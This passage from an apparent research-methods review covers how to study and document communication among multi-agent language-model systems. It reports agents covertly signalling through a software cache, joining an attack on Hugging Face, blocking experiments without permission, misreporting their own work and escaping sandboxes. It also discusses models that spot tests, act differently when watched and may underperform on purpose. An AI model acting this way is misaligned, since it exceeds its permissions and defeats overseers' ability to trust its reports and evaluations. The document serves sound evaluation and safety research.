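Closed experiments can underestimate what deployed agents will do. Eichhorn and colleagues set up an empty shared folder, but no agent used it. By contrast, agents in the OpenAI incident of July 2026 found that they could create directory names in a software cache that other agents could read, and used those names to ask for help.

Closed experiments can also overestimate how much agents would communicate in practice. In Eichhorn and colleagues' experiment, posting was free and the agents had no competitors, whereas a company's agents may have limited budgets and deal with agents that work for others. The models tested may also differ from those a company would use. For the season-one towns, Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper versions of each developer's models because the runs were long, and they acknowledge that the flagship versions might have behaved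 differently.

To support a claim that behaviour seen in isolation will also occur in deployment, a researcher could open the environment gradually, first to agents running on other models, then to real users and finally to outside networks, and check at each stage whether the behaviour persists. A better test would be to predict from isolated runs how often a deployed team will use a convention, write the prediction down, and compare it with the team's logs.

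### Do agents know they are in a test?

Deployment also differs from an experiment if agents can tell which one they are in. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. Given one transcript of each kind, a model that was guessing would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 50 per cent of the time. The models did so from 76 per cent of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 89 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

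These figures are probably an upper limit on what the models notice unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. The transcripts also came from chats and coding sessions rather than simulated towns. But a town where agents can punch one another and must earn energy to survive is not much harder to recognise as a test, and some AI Village agents assumed they were in a test even though they were working on the real internet.

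A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six open-weight models to separate test prompts from real ones, and did clearly better than chance with all six. This internal signal was almost useless for predicting when a model would mention being tested. They cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. A model that recognised the tests but didn't mention them might have passed the same assessment without raising any concern.

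*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* shows that a model may behave differently in tests without mentioning testing in its reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. They then removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65 points more often.

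The evidence on how recognition changes behaviour is mixed:

- Safer behaviour. Researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.
- Riskier behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, report that models can comply more readily with harmful requests if nothing real seems to be at stake.
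- Little change. Heidari and colleagues cite work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which open-weight models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested.

The purpose a model infers for a test may explain part of the disagreement. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests from a safety test 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries.

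This makes it hard to guess even the direction of the error in simulated towns. Flora burned the mixed town's library twice. If Flora had concluded that the library wasn't real, the fires are weak evidence of what it would do with real property.

Making the environment more realistic may not stop agents from recognizing that they are being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic. If the same holds for groups of agents, a plausible task will do more to convince them than realistic details such as live New York weather. Researchers could test whether agents' beliefs about their situation affect communication by telling half of the groups that they are in a simulation and the other half that their work is live, then comparing how they communicate.

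### From one model version to the next

In one scenario, Lynch and colleagues gave agents a reason to object to an experiment and counted how often they blocked or changed it without permission. Four successive versions of Claude Opus did so at very different rates, although all four told the team whenever they intervened.

| Model | Runs with an intervention | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
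| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 19% to 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 41% to 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 1% to 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 9% to 49% |

Opus 4.7 intervened far less often than Opus 4.6, so a researcher who had studied only 4.6 would have overestimated the rate for 4.7. That difference is too large to be chance, whereas the results for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are compatible with equal rates. However, Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5, so a low rate in a later version may mean that the scenario is less effective at provoking intervention in that version.

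Some successors behave much like the model they replace. In the shared-store experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, agents rarely or never read each other's entries, whether they ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash or its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash. To carry a finding over to a new version, researchers need to rerun the same set-up on both versions, preferably with several wordings of the prompt, so that the result doesn't depend on a wording that happened to suit the old model.

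### From words to feelings or intent

An agent may write that it is suffering or wants to keep humans out. Human writing is full of characters who suffer and conspire, so a model can easily produce such sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that it is difficult to separate behaviour that arises between agents from behaviour they retrieve from their training. The scaffold can also make such sentences more likely, as it did for the three agents whose prompts contained "suffering" scores.

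Secrecy is easier to test than feeling, because an agent that wants to hide something should behave differently depending on who is reading. An unreadable message alone is not evidence of secrecy, as the codes in GlossoGen show. A researcher could tell some groups that a person reads every message and others that nobody does, with the same limits on message length for both. If agents write in code only when they expect a human reader, concealment explains the code better than saving effort does.

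Investigators of the OpenAI incident had better evidence of intent because they could compare agents' reasoning with their actions. Baronchelli reports that they found that some agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as wrong and outside their task, but joined because helping the group seemed useful. However, the reasoning a model writes down may not be what caused its action.

To support a claim that an agent has feelings, a researcher would first need to show that its expressions of distress change with its situation, even if the scaffold never mentions emotions. These expressions should also persist when the agent is given a different role, and they should predict its choices, such as giving up points to leave a situation. Together with measurements of the model's internal activity, this evidence could show that the agent has a state that works like distress in some ways, but it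 would not settle whether the agent feels anything.

### From silence to inability

Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 posted nothing on Eichhorn and colleagues' message board in ten runs each, which is compatible with a posting rate of up to 31 per cent for each model. GPT-6 Luna ignored the note in the shared folder in all 30 of its runs. If those runs count as repeats of one set-up, the result is still compatible with the model responding to the note in up to 12 per cent of runs.

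Some agents in the folder experiment stayed silent even though they clearly could have communicated. A Terra agent planned to share its observations but finished without doing so. A Fable agent shared a dataset but wrote no message, so counting only messages would have missed that sharing.

To claim that a model can't communicate, a researcher would have to give it a working channel, a clear reward and an explicit instruction to use the channel, and find that it still fails across many runs and several wordings of the instruction. If the model starts communicating only when instructed, it previously lacked a reason or an inclination to do so. Even repeated failure wouldn't be conclusive if the model can recognise tests, because models can deliberately underperform in them.

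### When language models label the transcripts

Results can depend heavily on how researchers ask a language model to sort messages. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge how far models showed awareness of being tested, first on a scale from 0 to 3 and then on a scale from 0 to 100. For trained versions of the open model Olmo 3, it scored about 3 to 6 per cent of answers above zero on the short scale, but 57 to 67 per cent on the long one. The two sets of scores agreed barely more than they would by chance, with a kappa of 0.03 to 0.06, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper's main text treats the choice of scale as unimportant, but it determines whether models appear to mention tests rarely or in most of their answers.

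When a behaviour is rare, even a very accurate judge can be wrong about a large share of the cases it flags. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 70,489 actions in the season-one towns and flagged 81 as deception, 14 of them wrongly. That is only about one false flag for every 5,000 actions, but about a sixth of all the flags. The judge also received at most 300 characters of detail for each action. When a request to it failed, the software recorded the whole batch of 50 actions as innocent, which happened four times each in the Claude and Grok runs.

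The same judge scored the town that ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a model from its own family. Akkil and colleagues did not measure whether this made it more lenient. Li and colleagues found little family bias in a different task, in which six models judged whether conversations from real use came from tests. The average "test" score was 0.498 for conversations by a model from the judge's own family and 0.521 for others. All six judges shared a larger bias. Each rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most like real use, mainly because of how it wrote. Neither using a judge from another company nor deleting the models' names would remove a bias like this.

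The best remedy is to check labels against facts that the software recorded, such as balances and votes. For messages with no such record, two people can independently label a random sample without knowing which model wrote a message or what the judge decided. The sample has to include messages that the judge did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal the lies it missed. If people found five lies in 1,000 unflagged messages, a log of 70,000 would contain about 350 missed lies.

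### The case for long single runs

Short tests measure what the researcher has thought of in advance. In the mixed town, a Claude agent called Lovely placed 47 bricks in a five-column monument to agents that had died. A test of a few minutes would not have produced the monument, because the deaths it commemorated took days to occur. Akkil and colleagues argue that such objects are worth studying in their own right, and that scores alone would not capture them.

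Exploration of this kind has already led to controlled experiments. Eichhorn and colleagues designed their shared-folder test after the unplanned OpenAI incident. Lynch and colleagues first searched many simulated workplaces for worrying behaviour, then ran a fixed scenario 20 times per model to see whether the behaviour recurred. Because the search picks out striking cases, only the later runs can give even a rough idea of how often the behaviour occurs.

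Researchers can't test a hypothesis on the same run that suggested it. Akkil and colleagues noticed that their towns had diverged within a week, and suggest that early data might predict how a town will end, but they already knew the endings when they saw the pattern. To test the idea, they could start new towns, write down a forecast for each on day seven, and let them run to day 15.

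## How should a run be documented and published?

A forecast written on day seven of a run is convincing only if readers can check when researchers wrote it and what the agents did afterwards, which requires a public record of the whole run. A good record also lets outsiders test explanations that the original team never considered, such as the effect of a sentence in the prompt or a fault in the software.

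### What the record should contain

Researchers who simulate animals, drivers or households with simple rule-following agents had a similar problem. Their papers described models in so many different ways that readers often couldn't rebuild them. In 2006, the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues proposed a standard description, the ODD protocol ("Overview, Design concepts, Details"), which they updated in 2010 and 2020. It asks modellers to describe:

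1. the model's purpose and the patterns it should reproduce
2. its entities, their variables, and the scales of time and space
3. its processes and the order in which they run
4. design concepts, such as what agents can sense and where chance comes in
5. the starting state
6. any outside data that enters during the run
7. the details of each process.

Most of this carries over to language-model agents. Turn order, for example, belongs with the processes, and a live news feed belongs with outside data. But the protocol assumes that a full description of the rules is enough to rebuild the simulation. Much of what determines a language model's next message is in its parameters and cannot be written out as rules, and the provider may withdraw the model. *Guardrails Between Agents*, from a team at CoordX, rebuilt Emergence World with a later Grok model because the one from season one was no longer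 available. Researchers therefore need to publish what the agents wrote and did as well as the setup of the run.

| Item | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings, dates and the provider's endpoint (the address that receives requests) | Whether a different model or a silent update explains a result |
| All prompts, tool descriptions and automatic messages | Whether the wording suggested contact or supplied a phrase |
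| Scaffold code, including the rule for rejecting replies | Whether the software caused a silence or a pattern |
| Starting state: files, memories, roles and balances | Whether a phrase was there from the beginning |
| Time-stamped messages and tool calls, including reads | Who could have seen a phrase before using it |
| Memory contents after every change | Whether a phrase survived in an agent's notes |
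| Human interventions | Whether a person introduced a word or a goal |
| Dated software changes | Whether the agents changed or the scaffold did |
| Failed, discarded and pilot runs | How often the result occurred |
| Degree of isolation, with evidence | Whether a phrase could have come from outside |

Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend reporting the endpoint, the settings and the rule for rejecting replies, because a change in the format of a model's replies can get them rejected. They found that the format could change with the route their software used to send requests, and that matching the one setting that differed between routes did not remove the effect.

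A log has to include what agents read. In one run, two agents with different problems saved their answers under the same name, "eighth_term". One of them then read the other's number, noted that it was wrong and submitted its own. A transcript of messages would not show this accidental contact, because neither agent had sent a message.

Records of interventions matter particularly for season two of Emergence World. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site summarising a Bloomberg story, the company subjected the agents to phishing attacks and false information during the run, and the agents developed their hard-to-follow language afterwards. To judge whether the attacks played a part, a reader would need the date of each attack and the share of unreadable messages before and after it. If that share was already high before the first attack, the attacks can't have started the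 language.

Publishing only some runs can hide how much the results vary. In one version of the CoordX town, the software blocked 93 attempted crimes in one run and between 4 and 14 in each of the other four. Publishing only the run with 93 would have given readers a figure about ten times the average of the others.

### Evidence of isolation

Readers can't verify from a statement alone that agents had no internet access. For a closed sandbox, researchers can publish the settings that block the network, a list of shared storage, and a log of attempted connections. An empty log may only mean that the logging was broken, so a script inside the sandbox should try to reach a few outside addresses before and after the run. The researchers can then show that every attempt failed and was logged.

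If the run is air-gapped, the record should also list every file that someone carried across the gap, who carried it, when, and the file's digital fingerprint, a short string that a program computes from the file. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint.

Readers also have to trust whoever keeps the log. In one of the CoordX experiments, three simulated organisations shared a town, and one of them held the only log. The researchers programmed that organisation to cheat, and it deleted the records of 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld none of the 42 complaints from agents. Researchers have less reason to cheat, but they can lose part of a log or tidy it up without meaning harm. They can make later changes detectable by sending the log's fingerprint to an outside archive at the end of each day. Anyone who later receives the log can recompute the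 fingerprint and see whether the file has changed. This does not prove that the log was complete when the fingerprint was sent, so the connection tests are still necessary.

### Preregistering open-ended work

To preregister a study, researchers write down their questions and planned analysis before they collect data, and deposit the plan where nobody can quietly change it. This may seem unsuited to open-ended runs, whose most interesting events are often the ones nobody expected. But researchers can decide how they will look for surprises without knowing what they will find. The plan should fix four things:

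- The questions, such as whether at least three of ten agents will use a newly coined phrase with the same meaning.
- The number of runs, and what happens to runs that crash.
- The stopping rule.
- The coding scheme, which is the set of instructions for sorting messages. It should include borderline examples and, if a language model does the sorting, that model's version and full prompt. Jones and Hauert's numerical definition of a lasting term is precise enough for this.

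CoordX's four studies are a good example of how to document runs. Before the main runs of each study, the team fixed the hypotheses, conditions, run length and cost limit. When one run in the third study reached its $10 limit at hour 43 of 48, the team first decided to compare each pair of runs only up to the last hour that both had reached. It then repeated three runs with a $14 limit. The team published both changes, with the date, the reason and what it knew at the time, and also reported the incomplete runs. The main result was the same either way.

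The team also reported predictions that failed. It had expected the most crime in towns without enforcement, but those towns had 191 crimes, compared with 267 and 260 under two systems of punishment. Reports like this are more persuasive because the researchers designed the technology they were testing and had an obvious interest in its success.

Anything researchers notice after the run belongs in a separate section of the report, labelled exploratory. If they have enough runs, they can also test it. A team with 20 runs can read ten and write down what it expects to find in the other ten before opening them. Suppose the team checks 200 phrases for a difference between two models, none of the phrases really differs, and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to differ by luck in each set of ten runs. About ten phrases will appear to differ in the first set, and on average only 0.5 will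 appear to differ in both.

Preregistration can also cover when to discard data, which is much easier to do under a rule that already exists. One independent builder of a shared world for four models plans to run it in 30-day cycles and sort the hypotheses from each cycle by likely cause. If more than 30 per cent are attributed to the scaffold, the builder will publish nothing about the agents from that cycle. The builder chose the threshold by judgement, has a language model do the sorting, and had not tried the rule on a full cycle when proposing it.

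### What existing projects have released

| Project | Public | On request, withheld or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence World, season one | Prompts, roles, constitution, configuration and logs of one run per town | The simulation's source code and the repeat runs |
| Emergence World, season two | Configuration, tool list, governance documents and replays | Full record of tool calls, announced in September 2026 |
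| GlossoGen | Code, paper and project website | No separate transcript archive among the announcement's main links |
| AI Village | Description of the data | Nearly complete data after approval; exact prompts perhaps for vetted researchers; scaffold code not public |
| Eichhorn and colleagues | Paper with the full prompts | Code and data on request |
| CoordX's rebuilt town | Code, plans and logs of all 95 runs, including 16 pilots | The hosted model's parameters |

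The season-one release of Emergence World includes more than is usual in the field, and CoordX could not have rebuilt the town without it. The Emergence World paper mentions 20 types of relationship between agents but names only four. CoordX found 14 types in the logs and two more in the documentation.

The team did not have the simulation's source code, however, so it had to guess at other rules. Every agent died in the first two pilot runs, so the team added paid work. It later adjusted more rules until the town turned violent, as the original Grok town had. The violence in the rebuilt town therefore does not independently confirm the original result, and CoordX does not call its work a replication. CoordX had asked Emergence for the source code on 30 October 2026 and had received no answer when it finished its paper a month later.

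Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times but published logs for only one "representative" run of each, so nobody outside the company can check how representative those runs were. The missing logs have already led to a misunderstanding, as *Guardrails Between Agents* describes the study as five runs in total, one per town. Anyone working mainly from the published logs could easily make the same mistake.

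The gap is more serious for season two, because the claims about language depend on the transcripts. On 23 September 2026, SmarterArticles reported that the company had announced the full record of tool calls but not released it, and it does not appear to have come out since. *Guardrails Between Agents*, dated 30 November, lists logs only from season one among the released material, though this is weak evidence because the team needed only those logs. A study that Baronchelli co-authored in December used messages from eight simulated towns, the number in season two, so the company may have shared the data with some outsiders. The public replays let people watch a town, but counting a phrase or finding its first use requires searchable text.

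Size is probably not the main obstacle to publishing the full text. Season two used more than 850,000 model calls and nearly 50 billion tokens, or about 59,000 tokens per call. At four characters per token, that is about 200 gigabytes before compression, and much of it is presumably repeated prompts and memories.

The configuration files are useful even without the transcripts because they show that season two had a central bank and a reputation system. As SmarterArticles points out, agents with trust scores and a reputation to lose have more reason to develop words for trust.

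Schmidt Sciences instead made its GlossoGen platform open source, so anyone can rerun its scenarios, perhaps with a newer model. This is the best way to find out whether agents reliably develop codes. But checking the published examples still requires the original transcripts, because new runs can't show what happened in the original ones.

The largest of these releases, AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, contains about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memories that agents wrote for themselves and 1.14 million steps of computer use with screenshots. The screenshots matter because agents misreport what they have done, and AI Digest advises researchers to check agents' accounts. The chat's timestamps should also show when viewers stopped being able to post in it, since the reported dates conflict.

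The scaffold code is not public, so AI Digest publishes a dated list of changes to prompts, tools, models and memory. If the agents' vocabulary changes in a particular week, a researcher can check the list to see whether the staff changed the memory system that week. The list can't show whether an unchanged part of the scaffold caused a behaviour from the start.

Eichhorn and colleagues offer their code and data on request. This works only as long as somebody answers, and two people who ask a year apart may receive different versions. If a dataset is safe to send to any researcher who asks, a public archive with fixed versions is usually the better choice.

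### How to choose excerpts

Most people will see only a few sentences from a run of hundreds of thousands of messages, and researchers naturally pick striking ones. The sentence about a paper that "ate three cold hands" appeared in several reports on season two. DeepSeek agents also used "forge-smith" for an agent that builds tools for others, but that term, which an English speaker could roughly guess, got much less attention. A reader who sees only the strangest sentences will think the whole town talked like that.

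Researchers can still quote striking passages if they label them as striking and publish a random sample beside them. A sample of 200 messages per town is enough to estimate the share of unreadable messages in that run to within about seven percentage points. A computer should pick the messages, and the researchers should publish its random seed so that anyone can draw the same sample.

Each excerpt also needs its context, for example the 20 messages before and after it, and any earlier message that defines one of its terms. Ordinary passages serve as a control if outside readers get them mixed with the striking ones, unlabeled and in random order. The readers' answers then show how unusual the striking passages are.

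Counts also need context, which the full transcript provides. AI Digest notes that Claude agents in the Village have said "genuinely" 2.3 times as often as all the other agents combined. This may be a habit of the model, or Claude agents may write more. A researcher with the transcript can check by dividing each group's count by the number of words it wrote. Summaries are a poor substitute for the transcript. A language model wrote the dataset's daily summaries without seeing what agents did on their computers, and AI Digest warns that they contain mistakes.

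### The "secret language" headlines

The press coverage of September 2026 shows how headlines can exaggerate findings when quotations come out before the data. The Guardian reported the season-two findings on 15 September. The next day, Euronews ran a headline about a "secret language that baffled humans". The summary under it was much closer to the study, mentioning shorthand and new word meanings, "with up to half their messages becoming unintelligible to humans".

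The words "secret" and "language" in the headline go beyond the published evidence, and researchers had worked out the most common of the expressions that supposedly "baffled" people. "Up to half" is about right for the towns that were hardest to read, but it leaves out the two towns where people could follow almost everything.

In one sentence, the summary of Bloomberg's story mentions both the agents' hard-to-read language and their attempts to conceal activities. Both may be true, but a reader will probably conclude, without evidence, that the agents used the language to conceal what they were doing.

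Timing may have added to the confusion. Schmidt Sciences had announced GlossoGen on 14 September under the title "AI agents evolve their own languages". That claim has better support, but a reader who saw both stories in the same week could easily have credited the simulated towns with GlossoGen's result.

Researchers can usually do more to prevent a false story before publication than to correct it afterwards. Dhruv Batra, who worked at Facebook's AI laboratory in 2017, put a lot of effort into explaining that nobody had shut down the negotiating chatbots in a panic, yet people still repeat the story. Researchers can release the transcripts on the day they speak to journalists, with a short list of conclusions that the study does not support. For season two, "the agents were hiding their conversations from people" should have been at the top of that list.

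### What to withhold, and how to mark it

Some material should not be public. Agents that work on the internet handle names, email addresses, passwords and access keys, and agents that break out of a sandbox may describe in detail how they did it. Researchers should remove all of this but show readers what kind of material is missing and where.

AI Digest uses different labels for removed secrets, images and long blocks of encoded data, and flags screenshots it has replaced. It admits that many of these contained nothing private, and that its search for passwords may have missed some. It asks anyone who finds a password to report it.

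Automatic redaction is a particular problem for studies of communication, because a code that agents invent can look like a password. Software that removes random-looking strings might well delete "@D8fB" from a GlossoGen transcript, which would remove the main finding. Agents could also pass messages in encoded data that a filter removes as clutter. A person should therefore check a sample of what the software deleted.

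It also helps to replace each removed string with its own label, such as [KEY-3], wherever it appears. Readers can then see that three agents used the same string without seeing the string itself. The label should be arbitrary. If researchers published a hash of the string instead, an ordinary graphics card could recover a five-character password in seconds by trying every combination.

When a message contains a harmful method, the published log can keep the message's sender, time and length and replace the instructions with a description, such as "a way past the network filter". The owner of the affected system should get the full text. An independent reviewer who reads the unredacted log can confirm that the descriptions match the removed text.

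Researchers may also want to keep transcripts out of future models' training text. AI Digest's terms of access forbid training on its data without permission. Projects that publish openly can put the same unique string in every file, so that developers who want to exclude the data can find it.

### When isolation fails

If agents escape their environment, the researchers should stop the run, preserve the logs and immediately tell the owners of any affected system. They can publish a short notice as soon as it would no longer help an attacker, and a full account later.

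The events of July 2026 suggest that this timetable is realistic. Agents used the message board at OpenAI from 7 to 13 July. According to Eichhorn and colleagues' references, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers on 16 July, and METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation on 26 August. The UK's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own tests on 4 August. By contrast, the public learned of the German wiki from outside researchers, when collusion.wiki published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on 4 September.

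Researchers should report even a harmless breach of isolation. If an agent found an open connection and read one web page, that doesn't require an emergency notice, but the run no longer counts as closed. The report should state what the agent read and when, and treat any phrase that first appeared afterwards as possibly borrowed. If the researchers omit the breach and someone else finds it later, readers will have good reason to doubt the rest of the log.

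### A model entry for one run

The entry below describes an invented run of the naming experiment with irregular shapes, in which four agents may or may not see their own notes again. A reader should be able to learn the main facts in about a minute and then open the files.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 17 of 180; agents see their notes in the next round |
| Plan | Deposited three days before run 1; no amendments |
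| Model | Example-8B, version 1.2, with file fingerprint; temperature (the setting for randomness) 1.0; random seed 4417 |
| Scaffold | Version 1.4; code, prompts and reply rules attached; no changes during the run |
| Starting state | Empty notes; shape set 17 |
| Isolation | Closed sandbox on the laboratory's own computer, not an air gap; four test connections failed and the log recorded all four; no other attempts |
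| Human intervention | None |
| Length | 200 rounds, as planned |
| Record | 800 time-stamped labels and every version of each agent's notes |
| Faults | Six unreadable replies; the retry fixed four, and two counted as mismatches |
| Discarded attempt | Sandbox failed at round 31; partial log attached; replacement used new shapes |
| Planned result | 21 of 36 comparisons between agents gave a returning shape the same label |
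| Exploratory | Three agents shortened their labels after about round 120; not yet tested in other runs |
| Excerpts | Rounds 61–70, which a random number picked; rounds 161–170, which the researchers picked because shapes return there |
| Withheld | The operator's name in one file path, marked [NAME-1] |
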